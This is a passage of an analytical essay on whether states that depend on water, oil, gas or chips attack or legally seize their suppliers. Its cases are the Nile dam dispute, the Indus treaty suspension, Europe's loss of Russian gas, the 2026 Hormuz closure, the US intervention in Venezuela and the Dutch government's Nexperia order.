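Egypt's irrigation minister, Hani Sewilam, puts the country's renewable water supply at 56.8 billion cubic metres a year and its needs at about 123 billion (Khaleej Times, *Egypt-Ethiopia Nile dam dispute not over; Cairo raising new water security concerns*, 2026). Egypt covers 35% of the gap by reusing 23.2 billion cubic metres a year and some of the rest with groundwater and desalination. It also imports food that it lacks the water to grow. Ethiopia disputes how much of the need is unavoidable. Its water minister told the state news agency, ENA, that Egypt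 should reconsider growing so much rice and sugarcane and sending water to the desert (*GERD Proves Ethiopia’s Ability to Overcome Future Water Development Challenges*, 2026). He has a case about rice, but Egypt would still depend on the Nile whatever crops it grew.

Egyptian leaders have threatened war over the Nile for decades. President Anwar Sadat said in 1979 that water was the only thing that could take Egypt to war again. Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011. Two years later, a group of Egyptian politicians, unaware that state television was broadcasting their meeting with President Mohamed Morsi, suggested sabotaging the dam and supporting Ethiopian rebels. Morsi then said that all options were open. In 2020 President Trump predicted that Egypt would blow up the dam, and in 2021 Egyptian President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi warned of unimaginable instability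 in the region if anyone took Egypt's water.

Ethiopia went ahead without an agreement, filling the reservoir between 2020 and 2024 and inaugurating the dam on 9 September 2025. Egypt and Sudan sent nobody to the ceremony, and Egypt protested to the United Nations Security Council.

The GERD reservoir in Ethiopia holds about 74 billion cubic metres. Egypt claims 55.5 billion a year under a 1959 agreement with Sudan, which Ethiopia never joined, so a full reservoir equals about sixteen months of Egypt's share. Filling it in one or two dry years could have done great harm, but Ethiopia filled it over five rainy seasons. Mereja's *What is the GERD dispute?*, an explainer that draws on the Guardian, reports that independent research has found no major disruption downstream so far, partly because of good rains. Egypt, which also keeps a large reserve behind the Aswan High Dam, has feared a cut-off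 for fifteen years but has not experienced one.

The Egyptian government has not published its reasons for holding back, so they have to be inferred from the circumstances. The main reason is probably that water has kept flowing to Egypt. The dam is also more than 1,000 km from Egypt's border. It could be used to withhold water, but destroying it now would flood Sudan, which lies directly downstream and supports Egypt in the dispute. The danger to Sudan was much smaller before 2020, when the reservoir was empty, but Egypt did not attack the dam then either.

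Egypt has tried to pressure Ethiopia in other ways, by building closer ties with Eritrea and Somalia, which both have tense relations with Ethiopia. This resembles the indirect control that Kelanic describes for oil, but it has achieved little. Somalia's president even attended the opening of Ethiopia's dam.

The dispute has since moved from the dam's construction to its operation. In July 2026 Egypt's foreign minister accused Ethiopia of holding back water without warning and lowering river levels in Sudan (Elkabany and Sio, *Egypt accuses Ethiopia of 'politicizing' operation of Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam*, 2026). In September Sewilam warned that sudden changes in releases could cause an "artificial flood" or an "artificial drought". Both complaints concern timing and information more than the total amount of water, and an agreement to share data would largely address them.

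After reports that Ethiopia planned three more dams, Sewilam also said in August that Egypt would not allow them, according to Elkabany and Sio (2026), in *Egypt says it won’t allow new Ethiopian dams on Nile River*. Egypt had said much the same about the first dam.

On 2 November Egypt and Sudan issued a joint statement that called their water security "indivisible" and demanded a binding agreement. It also mentioned their joint defence pact, but The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026) shows that this passage was about Sudan's civil war and national unity. The United States has offered to mediate. The governments' last talks on Ethiopia's Nile dam, in 2024, stalled.

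### Pakistan and the Indus

Pakistan depends on the Indus and its tributaries nearly as much as Egypt depends on the Nile. The system waters about 80% of the country's 16 million hectares of farmland and supplies about 93% of the water it uses, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Minister Musadik Malik Sidesteps Indus Waters Treaty Remarks, Appeals For Dialogue* (2026). Several of the rivers pass through Indian-controlled territory before they reach Pakistan. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the total flow. The treaty lets India build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers but store very little water behind them.

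On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" and said it would stay suspended until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism.

Pakistan's National Security Committee answered on 24 April that Pakistan would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as "an Act of War" and respond "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power" (Pakistan's Press Information Department, 2025). The Wire's *Pahalgam Attack* interprets the last phrase as a reference to nuclear weapons. Pakistan's actual response was milder. It closed a border crossing, shut its airspace to Indian airlines, suspended trade and expelled India's military advisers.

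Pakistan threatened war over the loss of water, not over the suspension of the treaty, and India had no means of taking much water. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that India has not diverted the rivers, largely because it lacks the works to do so on a large scale. India has stopped sharing data on river flows, attending the commission that runs the treaty, and taking part in settling disputes.

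India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, two weeks after the suspension. But India struck first, and it said its targets were terrorist sites. IISS's *India's hardening policies towards terrorism and Pakistan* (2025) also describes the clash and India's aims in terms of terrorism. Pakistan, the downstream state, did not start the conflict, and water did not cause it. A researcher who matched threatened cut-offs with later disputes would still count the suspension and the fighting as a match.

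Since then India has begun building new dams on the Chenab, one of Pakistan's three rivers, and a tunnel to carry some of its water to the Beas, one of India's, according to Pakistan Today's *India Builds Chenab Diversion Dams, Pakistan Warns War* (2026). Large-scale storage or diversion is still years away, according to *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026). In the meantime India can affect the timing of the flow. An Indian news agency reported in June that the gates of the Baglihar dam on the Chenab remained closed more than a year after the suspension. A dam of this type holds too little water to stop the river for long, but a delay of a few days at sowing time can hurt farmers. Arab News' *Pakistan won't allow water to be used as 'instrument of geopolitical pressure'* (2026) reports that Pakistani officials have complained of unusual fluctuations in the river's flow.

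Pakistan has pursued the dispute mostly through the courts. On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains "fully in force" and that none of India's grounds could justify suspending it. The court also told India not to raise the dam wall at Ratle, another plant on the Chenab, above certain levels until 90 days after a neutral expert's decision, which it expects in July 2027. Latif (2026) reports the ruling in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*. India does not recognise the court and replied that the ruling would have no effect on its projects. In September Pakistan took the ruling to the United Nations Security Council in a letter, which India also rejected, according to Khan (2026) in *The river in between*.

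Pakistani officials have kept making threats. Geo News' *'Act of war'* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry repeated the "act of war" warning in June 2026 after a remark by India's water minister. The same month Musadik Malik, Pakistan's climate minister, threatened to "cut off that hand" which tried to take Pakistan's water. The chairman of Pakistan's senate used the words "act of war" again in November. Then on 22 November Malik visited Delhi, declined to repeat his threat and said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to. The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that India reiterated its position on the treaty.

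Pakistan, like Egypt, still has its water, and this alone could explain its restraint so far. India also has nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would do Pakistan far more harm than losing a river, so an attack that led to one would leave it worse off even if a cut-off were certain. Pakistan's warning relies on India likewise not wanting to risk nuclear war over a canal.

The coming years may be more dangerous than the first eighteen months. Once India has finished the tunnel and the larger dams, it could cut part of the flow whenever it chose, so Pakistan has a reason to act before they are complete. In 1941, Japan had the same kind of reason to attack early. But India is likely to gain this ability one project at a time, and Pakistan may never face a single step that seems worth a war.

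### Europe and Russian gas

Of these cases, Europe came closest to a full cut-off. In 2021 the European Union bought about 45% of its imported gas from Russia, and Germany bought more than half. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it stopped supplies to one European buyer after another, beginning with Poland and Bulgaria in April. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, in June and stopped it around the end of August. That month the European gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual pre-crisis level.

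No European government is known to have considered taking Russian gas by force. The fields are mostly in Siberia and Russia has nuclear weapons, so seizure was not a realistic option. Some governments used legal powers to take control of Russian-owned energy firms in their own countries, and saboteurs damaged the Nord Stream pipelines in September 2022, after deliveries had stopped.

Europe instead replaced Russian gas with other supplies and cut its consumption. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15%. Norway became the largest supplier, and the United States roughly tripled its sales of liquefied gas to the EU between 2021 and 2023. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022, after less than a year of work. EU gas consumption fell by about 13% in 2022 and a further 7% in 2023. Together, these reductions equalled rather more than half of the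 gas the EU had bought from Russia in 2021.

Europe was rich enough to outbid poorer buyers, including Pakistan, which lost cargoes of liquefied gas and suffered power cuts. The winter of 2022–23 was also mild, and governments had filled their gas storage before it began. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Europe turned out to be more sensitive than vulnerable, although it had looked highly dependent in the 2021 figures. It paid a great deal for about a year and then had new suppliers.

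### Why these states held back

| Case | Alternatives | Time to adjust | Military reach | Protector or deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1973–74 | Other sellers, lower use | Months, with supply reduced but not stopped | Yes | Possible Soviet response |
| Britain, Abadan, 1951 | Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Iraq | About a year | Doubtful | American opposition |
| Egypt, Nile | Very few | Stored water at Aswan, no cut-off yet | Limited by distance | Sudan's exposure to flooding |
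| Pakistan, Indus | Very few | Years before India can divert much | Yes | India's nuclear weapons |
| European Union, 2022 | Liquefied gas, Norway, lower use | One difficult winter | No | Russia's nuclear weapons |

Access to other suppliers is a good explanation for why the United States, Britain and Europe held back in the oil and gas cases, since all three could buy elsewhere and did. It can't explain why Egypt and Pakistan have held back, because neither has another river. But their water has kept flowing, and we do not know what they would do if it stopped.

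Military reach made less difference than we might expect. The United States could have seized oil fields in 1973, and Pakistan could strike targets in Kashmir today. Opposition from an ally mattered more for Britain in 1951, although Britain attacked Egypt in 1956 despite American objections. Eden's government had hidden its plans from Washington and gave up when Washington applied financial pressure.

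In 1941 Japan had lost a supply it could not replace and had a weak target within reach. None of these states met both conditions. Among the oil and gas importers, the closest parallel is Europe, which lost most of its Russian supply but could buy from other sellers and had no weak target within reach.

Threats were much more common than attacks. Pakistan has repeated its warning at least four times since April 2025 and Egypt has issued warnings for almost half a century, yet neither has struck a dam. Threats are easy to make and serve several purposes. Hunt thought Schlesinger's threat had helped, and Ethiopia's water minister accuses Egypt of using the Nile to distract its public from problems at home. A threat may also prevent the event that would trigger it. If fear of Pakistan's reaction slows India's building, the lack of an attack does not mean Pakistan was bluffing.

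Downstream states do sometimes attack. In 1964 Arab governments decided to divert the headwaters of the Jordan, which would have taken perhaps a tenth of Israel's water. Israel shelled and later bombed the works in Syria in 1965 and 1966, and the Arab states gave up the project. Israel and Syria were also fighting over land along the same border, so water was not the only motive. The site was close to Israel and held no reservoir that could flood anyone, and neither Syria nor its allies could deter the strikes. India's diversion works on the Chenab are also near the border and unfinished. The large difference is that India has nuclear weapons and a much stronger army than Syria had.

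Five cases of restraint, or four without Abadan, would be too few to show how often dependent states hold back, even if they were a random sample. If one cut-off in four led to an attack, four cut-offs in a row would still pass without an attack about 32% of the time. The cases are also famous, and in most of them the shortage was mild, short or only feared. A drought of several years on the Blue Nile, with Ethiopia holding water back to keep its turbines running, would test Egypt far more severely than the filling of the dam did.

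## Oil in 2026: the Hormuz closure and the Venezuela intervention

Two oil shocks in 2026 test the claim that dependence on a critical resource predicts seizure or sabotage of its supplier. In January, American forces captured the president of Venezuela, which has the world's largest proven oil reserves. In March, tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped, and dozens of countries lost much of their oil and gas supply at once.

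The closure of Hormuz is the better test because it largely avoids reverse causation. Most Asian importers had no part in the war that closed the strait, so they did not cause their own loss of supply.

### How the strait closed

Tankers leave the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman. In 2025 the strait carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. It also carried almost a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas (LNG). These figures come from the *Strait of Hormuz Factsheet* (2026) of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of 32 member countries. Only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had working pipelines that could take crude around the strait, and these had room for another 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day.

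The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping, laid mines and fired on vessels. Oil flows through the strait fell by more than 85%, from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). In early April the main price of North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel, more than double its level before the war.

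The United States first tried to reopen the strait by force. On 19 March it began an air campaign against Iranian vessels and drones along the coast. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. In early May the United States began an operation to escort merchant ships but suspended it after about a day. The two governments reached an interim agreement on 17 June and shipping traffic increased, but the truce collapsed three weeks later.

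The United States then reimposed its blockade in mid-July (Tan, 2026, *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*). By 14 August traffic had almost stopped again, according to Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*). Iran was attacking ships that tried to pass without its permission, and Washington said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely.

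Oil exports have since recovered much further than ship counts suggest. About 7.6 million barrels a day passed through the strait in August, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026), which reports the agency's yearly outlook. In October the Gulf producers other than Oman exported 18.4 million barrels a day by all routes, 26% less than before the war, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that a tracking site counted only 5.4 crossings a day at the end of November, or 6% of normal, but that figure covers only ships that broadcast their position.

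Much of the gap between visible ship traffic and export figures comes from pipelines and from tankers that switch off their transponders and keep close to the Omani coast. The US Navy assisted about 32 crossings a day in late November, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), whereas about 138 vessels a day used the strait in 2025. Iran's Revolutionary Guard disputes the recovery and says the extra oil comes from pipelines and reserves. For November, a researcher would record a nearly complete cut-off using visible ships but a loss of about a quarter using export figures.

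The crisis was still going on at the start of December. At least 30 ships were hit in October, twice as many as in September, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure events* (2026), a log of attacks and closures. Iran was still demanding permits and tolls, and said on 10 November that it would not reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions. The American blockade also remained in force.

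Iran's main role in this crisis was to control passage through the Strait of Hormuz, though it also produces oil. Of the 19.9 million barrels a day that left through the strait in 2025, 2.4 million were Iranian. The other 88% came from neighbours that wanted to keep selling. A customer therefore had nothing to gain by seizing Saudi or Kuwaiti wells, since the oil would still have had to pass Iran. Force could help only if it removed the missiles, mines and boats that kept tankers away. Iran and its allies also struck energy sites and data centres in the Gulf states, but as enemies of the suppliers and their protector, not as customers.

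### What the importers did

About 80% of the oil that passed through Hormuz went to Asia. George and Hughes, in *How the Hormuz Blockade Hit Asia*, describe how China, Japan and Vietnam coped. China bought 42% of its declared crude imports from Gulf states in 2025, and more than half if Iranian oil, which Chinese customs no longer declares, is included. Japan bought 95% of its crude from the Middle East, and 70% of that, or about two-thirds of its crude imports, came through the strait.

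Pakistan was the most exposed to the loss of gas. Qatar and the UAE supplied 99% of Pakistan's LNG and 53% of India's, according to data from Kpler published in the Catalan newspaper Ara. Europe bought much less from the Gulf. It took 4% of the crude that passed through the strait in 2025, and about 7% of Europe's LNG came through it.

The table adds the United States for comparison. The entries for South Korea, for crude and stocks in India and Pakistan, and for gas in China are rough estimates.

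| Importer | Crude imports exposed | LNG imports exposed | Stocks at the start | Main known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | More than half | A quarter to a third | 1.4 billion barrels, over half a year | Cut crude imports by 40%, used stocks and coal, urged reopening |
| India | Roughly half | 53% | About ten weeks, with companies' stocks | Replaced some gas with coal and oil |
| Japan | About two-thirds | About 7% | Over half a year | Released stocks, cut crude imports by about 40%, bought American oil |
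| South Korea | About two-thirds | Under a fifth | About 200 days | Joined the IEA stock release |
| Pakistan | Most | 99% | A few weeks | Mediated between the United States and Iran |
| France | Small | Small | At least 90 days of net imports | Joined the IEA stock release |
| United States | About 7% | None | Large government reserve | Air strikes, blockade, escorts, stock release |

The United States and Israel, which bombed Iran, depended on the strait far less than the Asian importers did. The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, estimates that oil imported through Hormuz met about 2% of American oil consumption in 2024. Israel buys its crude mainly from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and other countries outside the Gulf. As far as public reports show, no Asian importer attacked Iran.

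The first strikes came before the closure and provoked it, so they cannot have been a response to a cut-off. The later American campaign to reopen the strait fits the claim better, because high oil prices hurt American drivers wherever the oil comes from, and American diesel reached a record price. But the United States was also exporting more oil than ever. In Keohane and Nye's terms, it was sensitive to the closure but not very vulnerable.

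Much less is known about importers' quieter responses. Iran offered passage to ships that applied for a permit and paid a toll, which gave importers a way to recover supplies without a war. Shipowners that paid risked American sanctions and had little reason to admit it, so it is hard to tell how much passage Iran sold or to whom. It is also unclear how far India, South Korea and France bargained with Iran for their own ships. A country that escorts its tankers with warships is using its navy to protect supply without attacking anyone, so a study would have to decide in advance how to count escorts.

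Good relations with Iran did not guarantee a safe crossing. China was the main buyer of Iranian oil, but the Chinese crude tanker Gem No 2 was hit on 9 October and again the next day, causing a large spill off the UAE. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, attributes the attacks to Iran. China has repeatedly called for the strait to reopen. According to Gulf News, a newspaper in Dubai, China and other Asian importers may prefer private pressure and commercial adjustment to siding openly with Washington.

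### Why exposed importers held back

Importers lost less oil than the fall in traffic suggests. Before the war, the IEA had forecast a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day for 2026, and storage tanks around the world were unusually full. On 11 March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest such release ever. Saudi Arabia raised exports from its Red Sea port of Yanbu from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million by early June. American exports of crude and refined products reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May.

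Lower consumption made up for about 45% of the lost supply, or 6.8 million barrels a day, according to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey reported in the Indian magazine Business Today. Some of this reduction was painful. People drove less because they could not afford fuel, and chemical plants in Japan cut production because they were short of naphtha, the oil product from which they make plastics.

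China's stocks were especially important. Between February and May, China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day. Its 1.4 billion barrels in storage could have covered a cut of that size for about ten months, and would have lasted longer because its refineries also processed less crude. The cut left more oil for other buyers, so one of the customers most exposed to the closure helped relieve the shortage.

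Under the threshold formula, restraint was clearly the better choice for such importers, even if nobody expected the strait to reopen soon. With the earlier numbers, an attack is worth 26 to a customer that values a secure supply at 100. IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows that China and Japan were still importing about 60% of their usual crude in the spring. That reduced supply was probably worth more than 60 on the same scale, because buyers give up the least valuable uses first.

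The formula also assumed a 70% chance that an attack succeeds, which looks too high here. The US Navy, the strongest in the world, has bombed Iran's coast, sunk its minelayers and accompanied merchant ships, but tankers were still being struck nine months after the war began. American force has only partly reopened the strait, though US Central Command says it has protected more than 4,000 commercial crossings, including tankers carrying 2 billion barrels of crude. India or South Korea could hardly expect to do better alone.

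Those escorts also gave other importers a reason to stay out. A tanker bound for South Korea benefits from a cleared lane whether or not South Korea sends a ship. Without the American navy, the larger importers would have faced a harder choice between paying Iran, doing without the oil and fighting. Their restraint is therefore weaker evidence against a link between dependence and force than it would be if nobody else had used force.

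By the autumn, Iran and the United States were both holding back oil. Iran had closed the strait, and the American blockade stopped the Iranian crude on which some Chinese refineries relied. Iran offered at the United Nations to reopen the strait within a week if the United States lifted its blockade, but President Trump rejected the offer on 26 September. An importer that wanted its oil back therefore had reason to lobby both governments, but no reason to attack either.

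Vietnam had the least room to adjust. It bought nearly 80% of its crude from Kuwait in 2025 and had no large strategic stockpile. The Nghi Son refinery, which meets more than a third of the country's oil demand, was built for Kuwaiti crude and needs costly changes to run well on anything else. In early April diesel cost 145% more than before the closure. The government suspended fuel taxes and spent $217 million from a price stabilisation fund, and a Japanese refiner promised it 4 million barrels of oil. By May diesel was 51% above its pre-closure price. Vietnam had no realistic way to use force in the Gulf, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a stronger state would have done in its place.

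Japan and Vietnam were competing for the same scarce oil, yet Japan committed $10 billion in loans to help Southeast Asian countries buy crude. Japan had a selfish reason to help, since its factories use Vietnamese plastics. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which buyers arm against each other, leaves out this reason for buyers to cooperate.

Pakistan had a stronger army and a border with Iran, and gas generates about a quarter of its electricity. But reopening the strait would not have restored its gas supply. According to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, an attack on 2 March had shut Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, the largest LNG plant in the world, and it was still shut in the autumn. Pakistan needed the war to end so that Qatar could repair the plant, so mediation made sense even apart from Pakistan's wish to avoid a conflict next door.

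These cases can't establish that attacks by dependent importers are rare. None of the six exposed Asian importers (the five in the table and Vietnam) attacked, but even if each had an independent 39% chance of attacking, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. They also faced the same closure under the same American protection, so they are closer to one observation than to six. The sample is still better than a list of famous oil wars, because the countries were not chosen by outcome.

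Importers may have less room to adjust if the closure drags on. By the end of May, government stocks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fallen to their lowest level since December 1990. In November, with diesel above $200 a barrel, the IEA warned that the remaining buffers were shrinking. But crude stocks grew again in October, and the agency estimates that governments are building or considering bypass pipelines that could carry another 7 million barrels a day, at a cost of about $40 billion. The pipelines will take years, so if traffic collapsed again this winter, importers would have smaller stocks to draw on than they had in March.

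### The capture of Maduro and the oil deal

The United States attacked the government of Venezuela, an oil producer, after months of pressure on President Nicolás Maduro. It had sunk boats that it accused of carrying drugs, seized tankers, and in December 2025 announced a blockade of sanctioned ships carrying Venezuelan oil. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, captured Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president.

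In December, Trump had publicly demanded the return of oil rights, land and other assets that he said Venezuela had stolen from American companies. On the day of the raid, he said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time and that American oil companies would spend billions of dollars repairing its oil industry. A few days later, he announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil, and that the United States would sell it at market prices and control the proceeds.

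At the end of August the two governments announced a 25-year agreement intended to raise production to 1.5 million barrels a day, according to The Straits Times' *Venezuela’s interim president says US energy deal will last 25 years* (2026). It covers 17 fields, on which companies will pay a 16% royalty and a 34% tax on profits, according to the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az. At an oil price of about $65 a barrel, the Venezuelan government expects to receive roughly $19 a barrel and more than $209 billion in total.

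These figures imply that companies would extract about 11 billion barrels over the life of the deal, or 1.2 million a day. Trump put the reserves under the agreement at more than 65 billion barrels, so companies would extract about a sixth of them by 2051 if Venezuela's revenue estimate is right.

Trump said Washington had secured majority control of the reserves, while Rodríguez said Venezuela keeps its sovereignty over them. Khaama Press' *Venezuela Says 25-Year US Oil Deal Will Preserve Sovereignty Despite Trump’s Claims* notes that Trump gave few details of the legal structure and did not explain how the United States would exercise control. It is therefore unclear whether the deal amounts to a seizure. A Venezuelan government agreed to it, but that government took office because American forces had removed its predecessor, and it had reason to fear being removed too. The sequence resembles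 the 1953 coup in Iran and the oil consortium that followed.

### Need, denial or something else

The intervention in Venezuela would support the claim that dependence predicts seizure if the United States acted because it needed heavy crude. Many refineries on the American Gulf Coast were built to process heavy crude from countries such as Venezuela and Mexico, and most American shale oil is light, so their owners would welcome more Venezuelan oil. But Venezuela supplied only around 2% of American crude imports in 2025, and Canada sent far more heavy oil by pipeline and rail.

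The United States had also cut off this supply itself. It bought roughly half a million barrels a day from Venezuela in 2018, until its sanctions ended that trade in 2019. It later allowed the American company Chevron to ship limited amounts. If the government was worried about heavy crude, it could have relaxed the sanctions, which would have been much cheaper than an invasion. The day after the raid, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "We don't need Venezuela's oil." He had an obvious interest in denying that oil was the motive, but the import figures support his claim.

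The Hormuz closure made extra supply more valuable. It began eight weeks after Maduro's capture, but it may help explain the timing of the August agreement. By then the American emergency reserve was at its lowest since 1982, according to Insider.gr, a Greek business site. But the deal could do little to relieve the shortage. Venezuela produced 1.08 million barrels a day in May, so reaching the target of 1.5 million would add about 0.4 million. In August the flow through Hormuz was 13.1 million barrels a day below its pre-war level.

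A second explanation is that Washington wanted to deny the oil to China. Rubio also said that the United States would not let its adversaries control Venezuela's oil industry, and the administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 called for keeping outside powers from owning strategic assets in the Americas. China took more than half of Venezuela's oil exports and had lent the country tens of billions of dollars, much of it to be repaid in oil.

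However, China depended on Venezuela much less than Venezuela depended on China. China imported roughly 450,000 barrels a day from Venezuela in 2025, about 4% of its crude imports. A few months later it cut its total imports by ten times that amount without a crisis. Losing Venezuelan oil could hurt some small Chinese refineries that relied on its low price, but it could not seriously pressure the Chinese government. Trump also told oil executives in January that China could keep buying oil, with the United States as the seller. This suggests that Washington cared more about who ran the industry and collected the money than about keeping the oil from Chinese refineries.

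A third group of motives had little to do with oil supply. American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020, and Washington had treated his presidency as illegitimate since 2019. The Trump administration also blamed him for migration to the United States and wanted to weaken his ally Cuba. These motives explain why the United States targeted Maduro and why it attacked after years of hostility, during which its dependence on Venezuelan oil had mostly fallen.

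Oil was still part of the motive, but mainly as property and a source of income. Earlier Venezuelan governments had nationalised the assets of ExxonMobil and other American firms, and Trump presented the intervention partly as a way to recover them. The emphasis on oil came from Trump himself rather than his opponents, which is good evidence that he valued it. But he also wanted to persuade American voters that the operation would pay for itself, so his statements don't show that oil was the main reason for the intervention. The intervention fits best with a strong state that does not need the oil but wants revenue, a friendlier government and a say over who else can buy it.

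The oil has so far been slow to arrive, for reasons that fit Meierding's work on conquest. Foreign companies have to pay for most of the repairs. Darren Woods, head of ExxonMobil, told Trump in January that Venezuela was "uninvestable" under its existing laws. Rubio now expects almost $100 billion of private investment. John Kilduff, an analyst at Again Capital, calls security the main problem, and Jorge Piñón of the University of Texas at Austin points out that a future Venezuelan government could change the terms. That risk is especially high for an agreement signed under military pressure, because a later government could claim that Venezuela never freely consented.

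Venezuela draws attention only because it was attacked, so it is weaker evidence than Hormuz about how often states attack. The United States also took the leading role in both events, attacking two oil producers in two months although it depended little on oil from either. Both decisions came from the same president and relied on a military that no other importer can match. The two attacks count against a simple link between dependence and attack, but they are too closely related to show that states are generally more likely to attack suppliers they depend on little.

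## Governments that take legal control of a supplier

A state can seize a supplier without military force if the supplier's factories, shares or parent company are in its jurisdiction. In 2022 Germany took over Russian-owned gas and oil companies on German soil, although European governments could not take Russia's gas fields. The owner can sue and its home government can retaliate, but neither can easily stop the takeover.

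Governments can take legal control of a supplier in several ways. Emergency supply laws let a minister give orders to a private firm to keep essential goods available. Under a trusteeship, a public agency temporarily uses the owner's voting rights, while the owner keeps the shares. A court can also suspend directors or put an administrator in charge of the shares, usually because someone inside the company has complained about how it is run. Nationalization goes furthest, since it makes the state the owner.

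All of these cost much less than war. In the earlier example for the threshold formula, an invasion succeeded 70% of the time and cost 30, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of continued trade was below 0.26. Suppose a legal takeover succeeds 95% of the time and costs 5. With V still at 100 and s at 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.71. If V falls to 50, the threshold drops only to 0.66, whereas an invasion is never worthwhile. These values are invented, but they suggest that even moderately dependent states might use legal seizure, including when they think a cut-off is unlikely.

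### Nexperia and the Dutch order

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes transistors and other simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. The chips are cheap, but a carmaker that runs out of one type may have to stop an assembly line.

Nexperia's European and Asian operations could not serve customers without each other. The company makes most of its silicon discs, called wafers, in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, package the chips and test them. Before the dispute, one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

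On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used this law since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). It applied for up to a year and allowed normal production to continue.

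Karremans gave his reasons to parliament two weeks later, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He said that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned, and that the order was meant to prevent "a risky strategic dependence". In a second letter in November, the ministry said that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe. It also argued that Europe's supply was safer while Europe and China each needed the other's half of the company.

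Zhang's plan would have moved factories, but nothing in the letters suggests he meant to stop selling to Europe. The Dutch government therefore acted before any cut-off, to keep Europe from becoming more vulnerable. China responded to the order by blocking exports, so a carmaker that needed chips the following month would have been better off without it.

### The court's separate measures

On 1 October several of Nexperia's own directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Within days the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. One of its concerns was that Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers, about three times what it needed, from another of his companies. The judges said this "bordered on recklessness",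 according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

The Dutch state joined the case as an interested party, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) denies that the government had any part in the decision to suspend Zhang. Karremans also rejects reports that he took control of Nexperia, and describes the state's role as that of a supervisor. That description fits his own order, which gave him a veto but left Wingtech with its votes. The court's measures come closer to a seizure because they took those votes away, although Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and the court's purpose was to protect Nexperia.

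This difference mattered on 19 November, when Karremans suspended his order. Jacobs reported in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that control had returned to Wingtech, but the court's measures stayed in force. Zhang remained suspended and the administrator kept the shares. Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

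### China's export block and the split

China's commerce ministry restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October, and some carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda halted production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other sources, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nissan cut output at two factories.

The block eased after President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of October. China began granting exemptions to buyers of Nexperia's chips, and Karremans said he was suspending his order because deliveries seemed to be resuming. The company remained divided. Its Chinese arm accused the Dutch headquarters of stopping wafer shipments to Dongguan, while the headquarters said the Chinese arm was ignoring its instructions.

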